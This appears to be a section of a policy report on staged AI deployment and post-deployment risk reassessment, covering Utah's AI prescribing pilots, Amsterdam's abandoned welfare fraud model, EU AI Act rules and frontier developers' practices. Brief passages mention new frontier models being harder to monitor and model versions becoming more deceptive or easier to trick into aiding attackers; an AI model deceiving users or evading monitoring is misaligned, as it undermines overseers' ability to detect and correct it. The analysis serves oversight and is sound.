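The United States has no general approval system for frontier models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. The state can fine them for violations, but they don't need its permission to release a model. According to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026), government agencies were to help test Astra as OpenAI prepared it. Helping with tests gives officials information and perhaps influence, but no right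 to block a release.

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would forbid companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't specify a result that a model must achieve in the tests. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

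In his November essay, Amodei outlined possible federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies with access similar to employees', a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the overall pace of frontier AI. Nolan reports that the risk assessments would cover internal training runs, so they could reveal problems before a company had a product to release.

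Amodei's proposed speed limit would be a new kind of go/no-go rule. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version. Two weeks may be enough to run automated tests and read the results, but it leaves little time for outsiders to repeat them, and METR's review of the August Risk Report took much longer. If the evidence is still unclear when the waiting period ends, the company can go ahead and use the model unless someone has to approve that first.

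Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and says that compliance shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Lawsuits give companies a financial reason to be careful, but they usually come after someone has been harmed. To stop a dangerous release, a government would need access to the evidence beforehand, a standard for judging it, and the legal authority to block the release.

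## Pilots and staged release

An organisation can release a system in stages, first to a few people and then to more, and decide before each expansion whether to go ahead. A mistaken approval then harms fewer people. Later decisions can also draw on evidence from real use, whereas a decision to approve a full launch relies on tests done before the public used the system.

Suppose the benefits agency tries its fraud tool on 2,500 claims a month before extending it to all 50,000. About 2,450 of the 2,500 would be honest. The tool would wrongly flag about 39 honest people a month if it just meets its 1.6% limit, and about 122 if it wrongly flags 5%, as the agency first estimated. The agency would notice that difference within a month. At the 5% rate, a full launch would wrongly flag about 2,450 people in the same time.

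Before the stage begins, the agency has to settle four questions:

| Question | Possible answer for the first live stage |
|---|---|
| Who has access? | Caseworkers at one office, who check each flag before any payment stops |
| What do they measure? | Wrongful flags, fraud caught, and how long each flag waits for a check |
| What ends the stage? | Three months of results, then a decision by an official outside the project |
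| What happens on failure? | If there are more than 60 wrongful flags in a month, the office turns the tool off and returns to its old procedure |

A tool that met the 1.6% limit would almost never exceed 60 wrongful flags by chance, while a tool with a 5% rate almost always would. The agency should also investigate a random sample of claims that the tool didn't flag, because otherwise it won't know how much fraud the tool missed.

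The plan for failure is the easiest to neglect. If the office has already reassigned the caseworkers who used to screen claims, it can't return to its old procedure, so turning the tool off becomes much harder.

### Testing on real people under the AI Act

The AI Act exempts most research and testing done before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions (Article 2(8), reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory). Providers can test a high-risk system on real people either in a regulatory sandbox, which a public authority supervises, or by following Article 60.

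Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to write a plan for a real-world test, covering its objectives, methods, location, participants and duration. The national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, must approve the plan. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The provider must also register the test. It can run the test for up to six months and extend it once by up to six more. A test that meets Article 60's conditions doesn't count as putting the system on the market, so it can take place before the conformity assessment.

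Tacit approval prevents a slow authority from blocking useful tests, but a risky test could also go ahead because nobody had time to read the plan.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, participants must freely consent to the test after the provider has clearly explained it and any inconvenience it may cause. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs, and after a serious incident the provider must fix the problem immediately or suspend the test.

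These conditions would be hard for the benefits agency to meet. A claimant who needs the money may not feel free to refuse. The agency can restore a payment it stopped by mistake, but it can't undo an eviction that followed. It could reduce both problems by first running the tool silently, recording the flags without showing them to caseworkers, who would decide claims as before. But a silent run wouldn't show how caseworkers react to the flags, and some might trust them too much.

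The 2026 amendments let more providers run tests under Article 60 of the EU AI Act. The article originally covered only the stand-alone systems in Annex III, and now also covers products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for products in Section B, which include cars and aircraft.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults consent, answer questions and scan their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes (ABC News, *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah*, 2026). The AI prescribes only treatments applied to the skin. Patients with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions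 without a doctor*, 2026).

Physicians do less checking at each stage:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or referral to a clinician | Not specified |

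To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. Nolla has numerical criteria and a decision-maker outside the company, which few of the frameworks for frontier models provide. One boundary is unclear, however. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, describes the second stage as the next 500 or so patients, which would bring the total to about 600.

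Even a pilot with no errors would leave considerable uncertainty about the true error rate. By the same arithmetic as for tests before deployment, no errors in 100 cases is consistent with a true error rate of almost 3%, and no errors in 500 cases is consistent with a rate of about 0.6%. If 10,000 people later used the app, those rates would mean about 300 and 60 errors.

Nolla's 95% target allows physicians to disagree with the AI in up to 5% of cases. If the true disagreement rate were 8%, the AI would still have about an 18% chance of passing a stage of 100 cases, but less than a 1% chance with 500. The second stage is therefore much better at detecting a system that falls short, but by then patients receive their prescriptions before a physician has looked at them.

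Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of safety. A disagreement over the strength of a cream might count the same as a missed skin cancer. If the physicians see only the photographs and answers given to the AI, they may miss the same things it does. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so a four-week stage can show whether physicians would have prescribed the same treatment, but not whether it helped.

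The monthly sample in stage three is a much weaker check. Suppose 1,000 patients receive prescriptions in a month and 5 of the prescriptions are seriously wrong. A random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time. Nolla partly makes up for this by having a physician review every side effect and referral, but those reviews won't catch a patient who uses the wrong treatment without reporting a problem.

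Fadul told KSL that Nolla had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. That is far more evidence than the first two stages can add, but live cases can differ from prepared ones. A real patient may take a photograph in poor light or forget to mention a pregnancy, which rules out some acne treatments.

Utah had already started a riskier pilot in January 2026, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, including diabetes and depression. Physicians check each renewal before it goes through for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000.

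After about three months, Doctronic was still in its first phase, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Where physicians and the AI disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers had found ways a hostile user might exploit the system, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had planned to measure most of them in later phases.

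An absence of harm in the first phase is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be alone, because physicians can stop its mistakes. The state's Medical Licensing Board challenged the pilot, arguing that the Board was best placed to judge whether renewals met the standard of care. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the AI office refused to suspend the pilot, finding that the platform was operating safely and noting that physicians were overseeing it. That is a reasonable argument for continuing the first phase, but not for starting a phase with less oversight. The more useful evidence for that decision is how often physicians overruled the AI, and what would have happened if they hadn't.

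### How Amsterdam's pilot ended in refusal

Amsterdam's Smart Check is a rare example of a pilot that led an organisation to abandon the system. The city began designing it in 2019 to decide which welfare applications investigators should examine. It hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project in detail.

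The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Its designers chose a type of model whose scores people can explain, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. They also consulted a 15-member council that included benefit recipients. In March 2022, the council argued that the experiment affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It called for the city to end the experiment, but the city continued.

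Before the live pilot, Amsterdam ran its welfare fraud model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, then had experts reinvestigate the flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. The table shows the original model's results, taken from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
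|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appeared unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first two measures and to Dutch applicants on the third. When groups differ in how often they need investigation, a model generally can't equalise all these measures at once. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly. On that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

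The team corrected for this by changing the weight the model gave to past cases during training. For example, applications that did need investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality. The gap almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms, stated before the pilot ended that the model identified applications worth investigating better than staff and treated most groups more equally.

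The live pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications in mid-2023, contradicted both claims. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. Bias also returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city hadn't checked.

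The training data probably caused part of the problem. More than half of the past cases in it needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. A model trained on such data can easily flag too many people. The city could have fixed the excess flags by raising the score needed for a flag, but Lighthouse Reports considers the reversed bias harder to explain.

Chance may have contributed to the gap between women and men. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, or about 22% more women than men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. This supports the project team's view that it needed more time. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, suggested another 12 months.

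Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing a pilot that showed enormous bias. De Koning acknowledged that the city couldn't rule out that the model was discriminating. The decision was sound even if chance explains some of the bias, because the model also failed at its main purpose and a longer trial would have exposed more people to needless investigations.

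The accounts differ on whether the city could compare the model with caseworkers during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications, but according to Lighthouse Reports the model had fully replaced the old screening process. Staff still checked flagged applications before a full investigation, which could catch wrongful flags but wouldn't show what caseworkers would have decided without the model. A better design would have randomly assigned some applications to the model and the rest to caseworkers over the same months.

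The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser, said in 2025 that Amsterdam wouldn't use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought the idea was wrong from the start and that no technical adjustment could fix it. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied.

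Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was concerned that when Amsterdam stopped the pilot, it returned to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias but postponed it several times. It was right not to replace one biased process with another that was no more accurate, but rejecting the model did not improve the old process.

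### Giving a frontier model to selected users first

A frontier developer has another reason to limit early access if its model can find serious security flaws. Giving the model first to people who maintain important software lets them repair flaws before attackers have a similar tool.

Measure 5.1 of the EU Code of Practice lists staged access as one possible safeguard. A signatory could limit access to vetted users, expand it gradually as monitoring results come in, or initially withhold the model's weights from public download. Withholding the weights matters most for reversibility, because a company can close an account but can't recall copies of the weights. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) also lists user access as a basis for trigger points, so a company could run a new evaluation before each expansion. Staged access doesn't replace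 the full risk assessment before launch.

Google's own rules let it skip its usual pre-release assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible governance body would accept the remaining risk even for a model that had reached a critical capability level. If the model has actually reached such a level, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the deployment is safe enough.

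The reasoning is sensible, because a dangerous model may do little harm if only ten careful people can use it. But Google doesn't define "small" or "trusted", and the risk grows with the number of organisations that have access. Suppose each organisation has an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of an account. The chance that at least one does so in a year is about 5% with 5 organisations and about 39% with 50. Each time it adds testers, Google should therefore decide again whether the exemption applies.

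Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected users in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing. The users were about a dozen large partners, including technology and security companies, and around 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it wanted defenders to benefit first. It didn't plan to make this model generally available. Before releasing similar models widely, it intended to develop safeguards that block dangerous cyber uses and try them on a less capable model.

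OpenAI's early limits on GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, applied to its most advanced cyber functions and not to the whole model.

Restricted releases provide useful evidence about accidents and about how much a model helps defenders, but much less about misuse, because the company has chosen users who are unlikely to attempt it. A month without misuse among 50 security teams doesn't show that safeguards will work with a million unvetted users, so the company needs expert testers to attack the safeguards separately before it widens access. The choice of users also raises a question of fairness, because large partners can repair their software early while a small hospital or volunteer project outside the programme may remain exposed.

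### Who bears the risk, and who can end the trial

One objection to pilots is that a system may harm people before anyone knows whether it works. The Utah Academy of Family Physicians had "significant concerns" about the Doctronic pilot, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), and Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen called it a dangerous first step. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, didn't see it as a major concern. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts Sunil cites don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but want standards comparable to those for human doctors.

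The main defence of pilots is that existing services also cause harm. A patient who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine, and in Amsterdam, more than half of the investigations into welfare applications found no wrongdoing. But this justifies a pilot only if the people in it are likely to fare at least as well as they would without it. An acne patient can decline Nolla's app and wait for a dermatologist, but Amsterdam's welfare applicants couldn't choose how the city screened them, so the city needed stronger evidence before it started.

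Safeguards such as consent, decisions that staff can reverse, and a clear rule on who pays reduce the harm when a pilot goes wrong. Drug Topics (2026) reports that Doctronic has accepted that it and its physicians are liable for problems the AI causes. That gives the company a reason to be careful, although compensation may not fully repair damage to someone's health.

Pilots also create pressure to continue. By the end of one, staff have learned the system, customers may depend on it, and the team can usually explain a poor result as something that more time would fix. In the pilot's first week, Fadul told KSL that he hoped the acne service would eventually accept patients from age 13. The company has a financial interest in interpreting unclear results favourably, though none of this shows that it would ignore bad ones.

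An end date helps because continuing a pilot past it requires a decision. Utah's agreements last for a limited period, and the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) makes clear that the state isn't endorsing the company's AI. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says it can grant an agreement only by working with the agency that regulates the industry. However, the same page tasks the office with both protecting the public and fostering innovation, which could conflict when a popular pilot produces ambiguous results.

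Missing a target keeps Nolla from advancing to the next stage. The targets would be stronger if the state also required Nolla to return to the previous stage after a serious adverse event, or after agreement with physicians fell below 95%. Physicians would then go back to checking each prescription before it reached a patient while Nolla investigated the cause. Nolla would have to keep enough physicians available to do this throughout the pilot, even when their checks no longer seemed necessary.

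## What triggers a new risk assessment after deployment

Unlike a pilot, a system in full use has no set date when someone must decide whether to continue, unless its owner sets one. The benefits agency's fraud tool could screen 50,000 claims a month for ten years after a single approval, even if the labour market, the benefit rules and the tool's own software all changed in that time. To prevent this, the frameworks use six main triggers for a new risk assessment.

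| Trigger | Example for the fraud tool | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed interval passes | Twelve months have gone by since the last assessment | Code Measures 1.3 and 7.6; ISO/IEC 42001 clauses 8.2 and 8.4 |
| The model, data, use or users change | The agency extends the tool to housing benefit | AI Act Article 43(4); Code Measure 7.6; ISO/IEC 42001 clauses 8.2 and 8.4 |
| An incident or near miss occurs | A family loses its home after a wrongful suspension | AI Act Article 73; Code Measures 1.3 and 7.6 |
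| A measurement shifts | Wrongful flags rise from 1.5% to 2.2% of honest claims | AI Act Articles 9(2)(c) and 72; NIST MEASURE 3.1 |
| A supplier updates a component | The vendor replaces the language model that reads claimants' letters | NIST MANAGE 3.2 |
| Someone discovers what the model can do | Researchers find that the language model can infer claimants' ethnicity from their letters | Code Measures 3.5 and 7.6 |

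Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must repeat its risk assessment (clause 8.2) and its assessment of impacts on people and society (clause 8.4) at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed. An assessment can therefore start while the organisation can still drop the change.

In a table comparing the two frameworks, NIST matches these clauses to its own MEASURE 3.1. That provision calls for methods, staff and records to track existing, unanticipated and emergent risks, based partly on how the system performs in actual use. Staff matter because if the agency doesn't name someone to compare this month's wrongful flags with last month's, the number can double without triggering a new risk assessment.

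### Who collects the evidence

Under the AI Act, most of this work falls to the provider. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out planned post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check whether it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, they must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. As part of risk management, Article 9(2)(c) requires providers to evaluate any other risks that the monitoring data reveals.

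The provider has to write a monitoring plan before launch, as part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply. Many providers will therefore have to design their monitoring before they see the template.

The provider often doesn't have the most useful data. The vendor of the fraud tool can count flags, but only the agency knows which flagged claimants turned out to be honest. The Act requires deployers to monitor their systems and inform providers of problems, but the contract should also specify which figures the agency will send and how often. Article 72 doesn't cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement, so the provider of a police system may know very little about its errors.

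Deployers that are public bodies, or companies using certain high-risk systems, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system. They must update this assessment if relevant elements change during use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The duty applies from 2 December 2027. The benefits agency would have to update its assessment if, for example, it began using the tool on a new group of claimants, even if the vendor hadn't changed the software.

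In MANAGE 4.1, NIST adds people's complaints to the evidence. Its monitoring plans include ways to collect user comments, let people appeal, and let staff override the system. Appeals are useful to the agency because they arrive without anyone having to investigate a claim. But a fall in appeals might only mean that the form has become harder to find.

### The Code's intervals and conditions

The Code of Practice has two calendar rules for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. The update has to rest on a full risk assessment, though the signatory can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. It doesn't need to send the six-monthly update if any of these conditions holds:

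- the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report
- the signatory will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month
- the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model for every systemic risk the signatory has identified

The duty covers only a company's most capable models, so it can lapse when the company releases a successor, even if customers keep using the old model for years. After that, a new assessment of the old model depends on someone noticing a reason for one.

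Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to review its safety framework every 12 months after it puts a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that staff aren't following it. The review covers past breaches and whether the procedures will suit the models the signatory expects to have over the next 12 months.

At the pace METR reported, the length of tasks that leading models can complete would grow about threefold in six months and tenfold in twelve. A framework could be out of date well before its annual review, so the event rules have to trigger much of the reassessment.

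Measure 7.6 also requires an update whenever a signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for the model's risks being acceptable. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

- one of the conditions that the company listed in advance as ending its justification has occurred
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed or will change materially, for example through more post-training, new tools or more computing power for each answer
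- people use the model differently, or have built it into different systems
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- new findings suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, or better ways of testing have appeared

If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and report before it releases the changed version. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time", a phrase that a regulator and a company about to launch a product could interpret very differently.

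Several of these grounds can arise without any change to the model. For example, an outside researcher might find a way of prompting an old model that makes it much better at hacking. To make such discoveries more likely, Measure 3.5 commits signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including those with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

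The company decides whether its own justification still holds, which is a weakness. Uuk reports that three civil society groups wrote to EU leaders in November 2026, objecting that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing use. Otherwise, the AI Office may not learn of a reason to reassess until after harm occurs.

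### When an update becomes a substantial modification

EU law requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system only after a substantial modification, which *Article 3* of the AI Act defines as an unforeseen change that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. This is because companies update software constantly, and fully assessing every bug fix would take staff time away from riskier changes.

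The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that "may affect" compliance. That wording suggests a lower bar than the definition does. A cautious provider would investigate any change that could plausibly affect compliance, then record why it did or didn't reassess.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies the definition of substantial modification to a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. CERRE is a think tank, and its series on the Act received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. In the paper's clearest case, the retailer starts using the tool to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds video analysis. If the original assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial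 modification.

CERRE then describes four smaller changes that are harder to classify. The table sets out an argument on each side.

| Change to the hiring tool | Why it might be minor | Why it might reopen approval |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | The software and the type of data stay the same | The provider assessed it only for entry-level jobs |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | This is routine maintenance with the same kind of data | Accuracy may change for some demographic groups |
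| The retailer lowers the score needed for the shortlist | The vendor provides this setting, and no code changes | The tool's errors may affect different people |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | The vendor may have planned for such updates | Predictions may become significantly more or less accurate |

Repeating the original acceptance tests, including the results for each group, shows whether a changed system stays within the range that the provider assessed. If it does, and its purpose is the same, there is a good case for treating the change as minor. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it needs a new risk assessment, because a manager can change who is shortlisted by lowering the shortlist score in a minute, while engineers might spend months rewriting code that has no effect on any applicant.

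Whoever substantially modifies a system becomes the provider of the modified system, with all of a provider's duties. A retailer that adds video analysis to a vendor's system could therefore take on much of the vendor's legal work. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment even if nobody plans to sell the modified system. But CERRE cites EU product guidance that says companies needn't repeat tests on parts the change doesn't affect, so a new assessment may cost less than the first.

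Some changes don't clearly fit the definition. Suppose the benefits agency cuts the number of caseworkers who check flags. The tool stays the same, but the remaining caseworkers rush each check and miss more wrongful suspensions. CERRE lists changes to human oversight among those that may alter a system's risks. However, the definition refers to "a change to an AI system", and a provider could argue that the agency changed only its staffing. The agency should still reassess the risks, because losing a payment harms a claimant just as much when staffing is the cause.

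An update to one system can also create risks in others connected to it. In another of CERRE's examples, one hospital system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and other systems use that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses and decide when to warn ward staff. The vendor of the first system retrains its model on more patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows a plan made in advance, so on its own it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the other systems now receive estimates with a different meaning, and the ward system may warn staff less reliably even though nobody has changed it. To catch this, the hospital would have to test the whole chain after any part of it changes.

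### Plans that approve changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI medical devices request approval for some future changes when they apply to market a device. Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

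For example, a company might sell software that detects bleeding in brain scans. Its plan could allow it to retrain the model on images from two more brands of scanner and release the new version to hospitals if it still finds at least 92% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. If the FDA had cleared the software only for adults, the company would need to go back to the FDA before offering it for children.

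EU law similarly doesn't count a change as a substantial modification if the provider planned it in its initial assessment. Article 43(4) of the AI Act explicitly applies this to systems that keep learning after they go on sale, if the provider determined the changes in advance and included them in its documentation.

The main difference is who approves the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale. In the EU, the fraud tool's vendor assesses its own system, so nobody outside the company has to agree. CERRE describes the breadth of that assessment as a strategic choice for providers. A vendor might write that it "may retrain the model as needed to maintain performance", then argue that it foresaw every later version. A reviewer should check whether the plan contains a limit that an update could violate.

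The plan also needs a fixed point of comparison. Suppose a rule allows each new version of the bleeding detector to find up to 1 percentage point fewer bleeds than the previous one. Five updates could then reduce the detection rate from 95% to 90% without breaking the rule. Comparing each new version with the last fully assessed version would prevent this.

Google makes this kind of comparison for its frontier models. When a round of post-training ends, staff compare the new version with the last one that had a full critical capability assessment. They consider its size, origin, the types of data it handles and its scores on general tests, and may also run short versions of the tests for dangerous abilities. Before releasing the new version externally, Google requires another full assessment if both of these are true:

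1. The model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
2. Google believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

This saves a lot of work on versions that, for example, only write in a friendlier tone. But Google gives no figure for a "material" improvement, and its test applies only to gains in capability. A new version could be no more capable but easier to trick into helping an attacker, or more likely to deceive its users. Google has signed the Code, which also treats changes in a model's tendencies, its tools and how people use it as possible reasons to reassess, so Google can't rely on its own test alone in the EU. Google also uses the phrase "substantial modification" for its test, but the phrase has a separate legal meaning. A model could pass Google's test and still be part of a system that has been substantially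 modified in the legal sense.

### When the supplier makes the change

An organisation that builds on someone else's model may have little control over updates. NIST's MANAGE 3.2 calls for organisations to monitor the pre-trained models they use as part of regular maintenance. The benefits agency could ask its vendor for 30 days' notice of a new language model and continued access to the old one during that time. It could then run both versions on the same 20,000 past claims.

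The agency should compare the old and new versions claim by claim, because their error totals can match even when they flag different people. If each version flags 300 honest claims, the error rate hasn't changed. But if only 120 of those claims are the same, the update would expose 180 people to a wrongful suspension they would not have faced under the old version. Those people may have something in common, such as writing in a second language. The agency can find that out before the switch, while it can still refuse the update or ask the vendor to fix it.

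If the vendor gives no notice of changes and no access to the old version, the agency can send the same few hundred test claims through the tool every day. A sudden change in the answers suggests that someone has changed a component. The agency can then investigate whether the new version is worse, which the daily test doesn't show.

### Incidents and near misses

A serious incident is one trigger for a new risk assessment. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports partly as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns in high-risk systems.

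The Act and the Code have similar deadlines for a first report:

| What happened | AI Act, high-risk systems | Code, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

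These are the latest dates, and a provider under the Act has to report earlier if it establishes a likely link between the system and the harm. The Act's limits of 2, 10 or 15 days run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. The Code's period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, which could be weeks later if investigators first have to work out what an attacker used.

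After the report, the European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to investigate without delay, reassess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the causes. Otherwise, a quick fix could destroy the evidence of how the fault arose.

Article 73 requires only an assessment of the incident, which is narrower than a new assessment of the whole system. If the fraud tool wrongly stops a payment because of a payroll error and a family loses its home, the vendor might correct that error and close the case. But the agency should also ask which of its earlier assumptions were wrong. If it assumed caseworkers would restore payments within two days, and this one took three weeks, every other suspension is riskier than the agency thought.

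In November 2026, after the year's safety incidents, the Commission requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk, the Commission wants to know how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. If monitoring catches less than a company assumed when it approved a model, the company needs to review that approval even if no incident has occurred.

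Near misses get much less attention in the Act. If a caseworker notices a wrongful flag an hour before the payment stops, nobody suffers serious harm, so Article 73 doesn't apply. The provider might still find the case through its own monitoring. The Code explicitly lists near misses, including those involving similar models, among the reasons for updating a Model Report or reviewing a framework.

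Reassessing risk after near misses is better for prevention than waiting for harm, because near misses are usually more common than disasters and can reveal the same fault earlier. Suppose an agency's caseworkers catch 95% of a certain kind of error by an AI system. On average, they will catch about 19 such errors for each one that harms a claimant. However, people may stop reporting near misses if each report leads to weeks of paperwork. The agency could accept two-sentence reports and reassess only when several near misses have the same cause, or when a single one could have led to very serious harm.

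### Measuring drift

Drift rarely produces an obvious event, so someone has to measure it. A common measure is the population stability index, which lenders have long used to check whether new loan applicants resemble the people a credit score was built on. It compares the share of cases in each score band at approval with the share now. If b is a band's share at approval and a is its share today, the index is

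PSI = Σ (a − b) × ln(a / b),

where Σ means adding up the results for all the bands.

When the agency approved the fraud tool, it divided claims into four equal groups by risk score. A year later, it uses the same score limits on a new month of claims:

| Score band | Share at approval | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Second highest | 25% | 25% | 0 |
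| Second lowest | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Lowest risk | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.13 |

By the usual convention, an index below 0.1 means little change, between 0.1 and 0.25 a moderate change worth investigating, and above 0.25 a major one. The index here is 0.13, so the agency should look for the cause. Perhaps more people have irregular work, or perhaps an employer's payroll data has stopped arriving, which makes its workers' incomes look hidden. The index doesn't show the cause or even the direction of the change, since it would also be 0.13 if the lowest-risk band had grown to 40% and the highest had shrunk to 15%.

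The cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.25 are conventions that don't reflect how much harm a change does. In the earlier recession example, the share of honest claimants with irregular work rose from 10% to 20%, which pushed wrongful flags well above the agency's limit. The index for that change is only 0.08, so an analyst who followed the convention would report little change while the tool stopped payments to about 350 additional honest claimants every month.

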